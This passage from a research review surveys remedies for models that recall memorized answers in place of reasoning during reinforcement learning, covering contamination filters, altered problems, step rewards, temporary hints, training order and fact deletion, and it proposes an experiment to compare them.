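Such problems may be common. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates, which are examples that differ from a test problem in wording but teach a model enough to solve it. They found at least one for every MBPP problem and for 76% of a set of programming contest problems. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the duplicates for the contest problems and 0.6% of those for MBPP. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data also contained exact copies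 of about half the test problems in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Its developers have since fixed this.

Better filters would make test scores more trustworthy but do little to stop recall from competing with reasoning for reward. A model can earn reward through recall on any reinforcement learning problem it saw during pretraining, whether or not that problem is also in a test. Chang and colleagues collected many of their problems from public repositories, where GLM's developers could have found them too. To remove this overlap, the researchers would have to compare their problems with GLM's pretraining text instead of with benchmarks, and few companies publish their pretraining text.

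### New problems and altered ones

Developers can avoid most of the overlap by generating problems with programs. Chang and colleagues used 134 puzzle generators to produce 20,226 of the 121,161 problems for the reasoning stage, but didn't measure the puzzles' contribution separately. Wu and colleagues also generated their arithmetic problems, to rule out leaked answers. Generating problems takes little computation, but a program has to be able to write each problem and check its answer, which is much easier for arithmetic than for organic chemistry.

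Another option is to alter existing problems. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this with SFT, not reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on either exact copies or altered versions of half of the MBPP problems, then tested it on the original problems from both halves. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Fine-tuned on | Half used in training | Other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
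| Nothing | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Altered versions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

The model scored 14 points higher on the problems it was trained on than on the others when the training used exact copies, and 1.5 points higher when it used altered versions. The smaller gap is consistent with the altered versions teaching the model methods instead of answers. But the standard errors are 3 to 4 points, and Olmo 3 had already been trained on semantic duplicates of all these problems.

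Results on MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, are less encouraging. Training on altered versions of half the puzzles raised accuracy from 66% to about 86% on both halves, but accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles did not improve. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, because the model learned something common to these puzzles that didn't help elsewhere. The detective puzzles are a weak check, since the model did little better than guessing on them throughout. Still, altering problems only makes stored answers useless, and a model can also learn a narrow method that works on every altered version of one family of problems but not on other families.

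### Choosing problems by difficulty

Chang and colleagues describe their choice of problems as the most important decision in the reasoning stage. They first removed problems that a strong model, GPT-OSS-120B, never solved, because many were faulty or unsolvable in practice. They then removed problems that their own model never solved or solved more than 80% of the time. They repeated this selection during training, sampling 16 attempts at each of 1,024 problems to fill a batch of 256. This can require generating four times as many attempts as the update uses.

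The stage raised the model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 68.2% to 73.5%. Its scores on the 2025 and 2026 AIME fell by less than 3 points, or less than one problem per test. These figures cover the whole stage, so they don't show how much the filters contributed.

After experiments with arithmetic stories, Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar filter, which keeps problems that the model fails on a single attempt but sometimes solves when given many attempts. They also suggest selecting problems again as the model improves.

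Difficulty filters don't distinguish recalled answers from derived ones. They drop a problem whose answer the model always recalls, but the model would have learned nothing from that problem under GRPO anyway. Suppose a model recalls an answer on half of its attempts and never derives it. The filter keeps the problem because a 50% success rate looks ideal, and reinforcement learning then strengthens recall.

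A developer could catch this case by also testing the model on an altered version of the problem. If the model solves the original half the time but never solves the altered version, its successes probably come from memory. This would roughly double the amount of sampling, and neither Chang's nor Zhang's group reports trying it.

### Rewarding the steps

Rewarding the steps as well as the answer makes a bare recalled answer worth less. Zhang and colleagues could do this exactly, because they had generated their problems from diagrams that specify every step. They used the reward

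reward = α × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × (share of steps that are right)

They also tried a strict version that gives a reward only if the answer and every step are correct. The table compares the rewards for three invented attempts at a ten-step problem, with α = 0.2.

| Attempt | Answer only | Mixed reward | Strict reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, 2 steps right | 1 | 0.36 | 0 |
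| Wrong answer, 9 steps right | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Right answer, 10 steps right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mixed reward gives a higher score to a nearly complete derivation than to a correct answer that skips the derivation. Zhang and colleagues found that checking steps raised pass@1 by 4–5% on problems with 15–20 operations, and that this mixture gave the best balance between correct answers and consistent reasoning. But their models had no stored answers to these problems, so the experiment shows that the reward improves reasoning, but not that it discourages recall.

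Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, measured something closer to recall. A miracle step is a sudden jump to a correct result without a valid derivation. To find out where such results come from, they made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer without reasoning and listed its 64 most likely answers. The list included the right answer for 33–73% of problems, depending on the test. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the right answer about 6% of the time. The model's list included the right answer for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems that the model had solved through other kinds of faulty reasoning.

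The model could therefore often reach the answer without the written steps. It might have memorized the answer or made a quick estimate. Mang and colleagues say the link to memorization is only a correlation.

In one remedy, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking guide for each problem, and a smaller model used the guides to score solutions from 0 to 10. One copy of Qwen3 was trained on these scores and another on final answers alone. Training on the scores cut the number of miracle steps from 175 to 50. On AIME 2024, the copy trained on scores produced at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts for 62.6% of problems, compared with 26.7% for the copy trained on answers. Gemini also judged which solutions were sound, so the trained model could have learned to write in a way that Gemini tends to rate as sound, but a manual check found no such bias.

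The method needs a model that can already solve the training problems, since Mang and colleagues discarded any on which Gemini's answer differed from the official one. It also made the solutions longer, and cases of errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Step rewards can discourage a model from recalling bare answers, but a model that has memorized a complete worked solution will pass any check of its steps, and only altered problems can expose that kind of recall.

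### Hints that go away

A model that fails every attempt at a problem might succeed with help from a written solution, but it might also just copy the solution. Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, try to get the help without the copying:

1. The model attempts every problem once through without hints.
2. If it fails all its attempts at a problem, the next round shows it the first part of the written solution. Each further failure adds a part, and each success takes one away.
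3. A guided attempt counts only if it scores higher than every unguided attempt at the same problem.
4. The model then learns to write that successful attempt when it sees the problem without the hint.

With four unguided attempts per problem, the hints tend to shrink once the model's success rate passes 1 − 2^(−1/4), or about 16%.

Phan and colleagues used this to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It averaged 26.8% on four mathematics tests, compared with 19.7% with ordinary GRPO, and 32.2% on three tests of science and general knowledge, compared with 28.3%. Both methods used the same number of attempts. Unlike ordinary GRPO, this method needs a written solution for every training problem.

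A simulation showed why the hints must be temporary. When the model could always see the full solution, it learned to copy the answer, and its accuracy fell to 1%, no better than chance, once the solution was removed. With temporary hints, it solved 99.5% of new hard problems, while GRPO without hints solved none. The written solutions contained systematic errors, and a model that imitated them directly reached only 12.8%.

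Phan and colleagues didn't test the method on problems whose answers a model had memorized. The method could even add to the memorization, because a model that keeps failing eventually gets the whole solution, and step 4 then trains it to reproduce what it may have copied. The better scores on other tests suggest that this isn't the main effect, but a test on altered training problems would show how often it happens.

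In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) add hints before training instead. When a model fails a problem, a second model that has the official solution cuts the attempt off at its last correct step and inserts a hint so that the first model can continue. Fine-tuning on these repaired attempts gave better results on AIME and olympiad proofs than fine-tuning on the unrepaired ones. Proofs are a useful test here because they have no short final answer to recall, although a model can still memorize a whole proof.

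### Introducing reasoning earlier

Unlike the remedies so far, mid-training changes the sequence of training stages. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether it prepares a model for reinforcement learning. They divided a fixed amount of computation between the two stages, using problems with 11–14 operations in both. On problems with 15–20 operations, the combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points. Using 80% of the computation for reinforcement learning worked well on these harder problems, while using 20% gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11–14 operations. Mid-training takes relatively little computation, since they estimate that each problem in reinforcement learning used as much as about 20,000 tokens of mid-training.

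These problems were all new to the models. With real data, mid-training could make models rely more on recall if it included solutions to the problems later used in reinforcement learning.

Han and colleagues wanted to use rewards from the start of training, on synthetic tasks. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, instead reward reasoning about ordinary text, late in pretraining. The model reads part of a document and writes a thought before it predicts the next token. Its reward is

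reward = log p(next token | text and thought) − log p(next token | text alone)

A slowly updated copy of the model supplies the second term of the reward. If the copy gives the next token a probability of 20% and the thought raises it to 50%, the reward is log(0.5 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.92. The reward is negative if the thought makes the prediction worse. Computing the reward doesn't require a program to check an answer.

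Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter Nvidia model this way on 250 million tokens. It averaged 61.3% on mathematics and science tests, compared with 42.8% for the ordinary version. Some of this gain may come from answering in a better format, because its score on the knowledge test MMLU rose from 54% to 79%, and so little text can't have taught it that many facts. After both versions went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, it averaged 68.1% and the ordinary version 65.3%, so its lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8. On the science tests, averaged over four sampled runs, the ordinary version was 2 points ahead.

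The method also takes much more computation per token than ordinary training. For a smaller Qwen3 model, 170 million tokens of it took as much computation as 6 billion tokens of ordinary training. With that same computation, the method still reached a higher average score, 43.4% against 38.0% for ordinary training.

This reward could strengthen recall as well as reasoning. If a model has memorized a passage perfectly, it can predict the next token without generating a thought first, so a thought earns almost no reward. But if it remembers the passage only partly, a thought that helps it recall the rest earns a reward. Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning helps models recall facts in much this way. Hatamizadeh and colleagues measured only benchmark scores, so they can't tell how often thoughts earn the reward by aiding recall.

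In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (June 2026) tested how early ordinary reinforcement learning can begin. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO to versions saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens, GRPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. After 10 billion, GRPO alone worked about as well as SFT followed by GRPO. Between those points, some runs did not improve at all, and the reported scores exclude them.

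Early reinforcement learning worked less well on the harder MATH problems. A model four times as large gained no more than the small one, but adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining increased the gain considerably. This increase is evidence against the idea that pretraining crowds out reasoning, at least when the extra text is relevant to the task.

Bansal and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with and without earlier SFT on the same questions. Pass@1 rose in both cases, but pass@32 rose only without SFT and fell slightly after it. They suggest that a model that has already seen solutions to these questions refines what it knows instead of looking for new approaches. This fits the worry that memorized solutions crowd out reasoning, but they didn't test whether the model was reciting them.

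*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the boundaries between training stages. It treats a model's own correct attempts as another kind of training text and mixes them with the ordinary kind. If a model solves a problem in 2 of 8 attempts, each correct attempt gets a weight of 4, so a hard problem counts as much as an easy one.

One study compared mixed and staged training on logic puzzles, using a model with 124 million parameters. The best mixtures beat the best staged training, even on puzzles larger than those the model was trained on. Some of these mixtures repeated the same worked solutions about four times during pretraining. In staged training, too much training on those solutions lowered the final score. Repeating solutions may therefore do less harm when they are mixed with other text.

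Mixing has drawbacks too. At intermediate budgets, staged training raised accuracy on puzzles of familiar sizes more efficiently than mixing did. In a larger model trained on real mathematics, more text in the mixture preserved more of its general ability but lowered its accuracy in programming. Developers also have to find a good mixture, and Song and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing one.

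These studies show that the order of training affects how efficiently a model learns and how many problems it can eventually solve. None measured whether starting earlier reduces recall. A model has stored less after 4 billion tokens than after 50 billion, but it can still memorize the answers later if pretraining continues.

### Moving facts out or deleting them

If the problem is a lack of capacity, keeping facts outside the network from the start looks safer than deleting them afterward. The fact database and DeepSeek's Engram table didn't make models noticeably worse, but Goodfire's curvature edit hurt arithmetic performance.

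Deletion takes much less compute because it works on a finished model, while both kinds of outside memory required training a new network. Only the deletion experiment measured recall directly, and none of the three experiments included reinforcement learning.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Target | Evidence | Main cost | Tested against recall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing test overlap | Inflated test scores | Chang and colleagues found 68 leaked matches in mathematics and science | Misses most reworded problems | No |
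| Altered problems | Competition for reward | Gap between practiced and new MBPP problems was 1.5 points instead of 14 | Can teach a narrow method | Partly, with SFT only |
| Difficulty filter | Wasted attempts | GPQA rose 5.3 points over the whole stage | Up to four times as many attempts | No |
| Rewarding steps | Competition for reward | 71% fewer miracle steps | Needs a strong model to write marking guides | Partly |
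| Temporary hints | Problems the model never solves | Mathematics average of 26.8% instead of 19.7% | Needs written solutions | Only for copying, in a simulation |
| Mid-training | Order of training | 10.8 points on the hardest problems | Needs text close to the model's limits | No |
| Reward in pretraining | Order of training | 68.1% instead of 65.3% after later training | About 35 times the computation per token | No |
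| Early reinforcement learning | Order of training | GSM8K rose from 2% to 18% after 4 billion tokens | Some early runs fail | No |
| Mixed training | Order of training | Best mixtures beat best staged training on puzzles | Needs a well-chosen mixture | No |
| Outside memory | Competition for capacity | BBH rose 5 points with Engram | Needs a new network | No |
| Deleting stored text | Competition for capacity | Exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4% | GSM8K fell 23 points | Yes |

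One experiment could compare most of these remedies. Researchers would generate several thousand competition-style problems, each with a variant that has different numbers and a different answer. They would add the original problems and their answers to one model's pretraining text and train a matched model without them. Before any reinforcement learning, they would check that the first model had memorized the problems by giving it part of each one and having it complete the rest.

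Both models would then go through reinforcement learning on the originals, once with a reward for the final answer alone and once with each remedy, using the same amount of computation each time. The main measure would be accuracy on the twins, because the memorized answers are wrong there.

Suppose that, with the ordinary reward, the clean model gains 20 points on the twins and the contaminated model gains 12, so recall has reduced the gain by 8 points. If step rewards raise the contaminated model's gain to 18 and leave the clean model's at 20, they have recovered 6 of those points. If they raise both gains by 6, the gap is still 8 points, so they have improved training in general without reducing the effect of recall.

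Half of the planted problems should include full solutions and half only final answers, since step rewards should help mainly with the answer-only problems. With 1,000 twins and an accuracy of about 50%, the margin of error for a difference between two models is about 4.4 points. Each condition would also need several runs. To test whether starting reinforcement learning earlier helps, researchers could plant the problems either before or after the first rewards. If the model recalls less when the problems come afterward, learning to reason first gives some protection against memorized answers.
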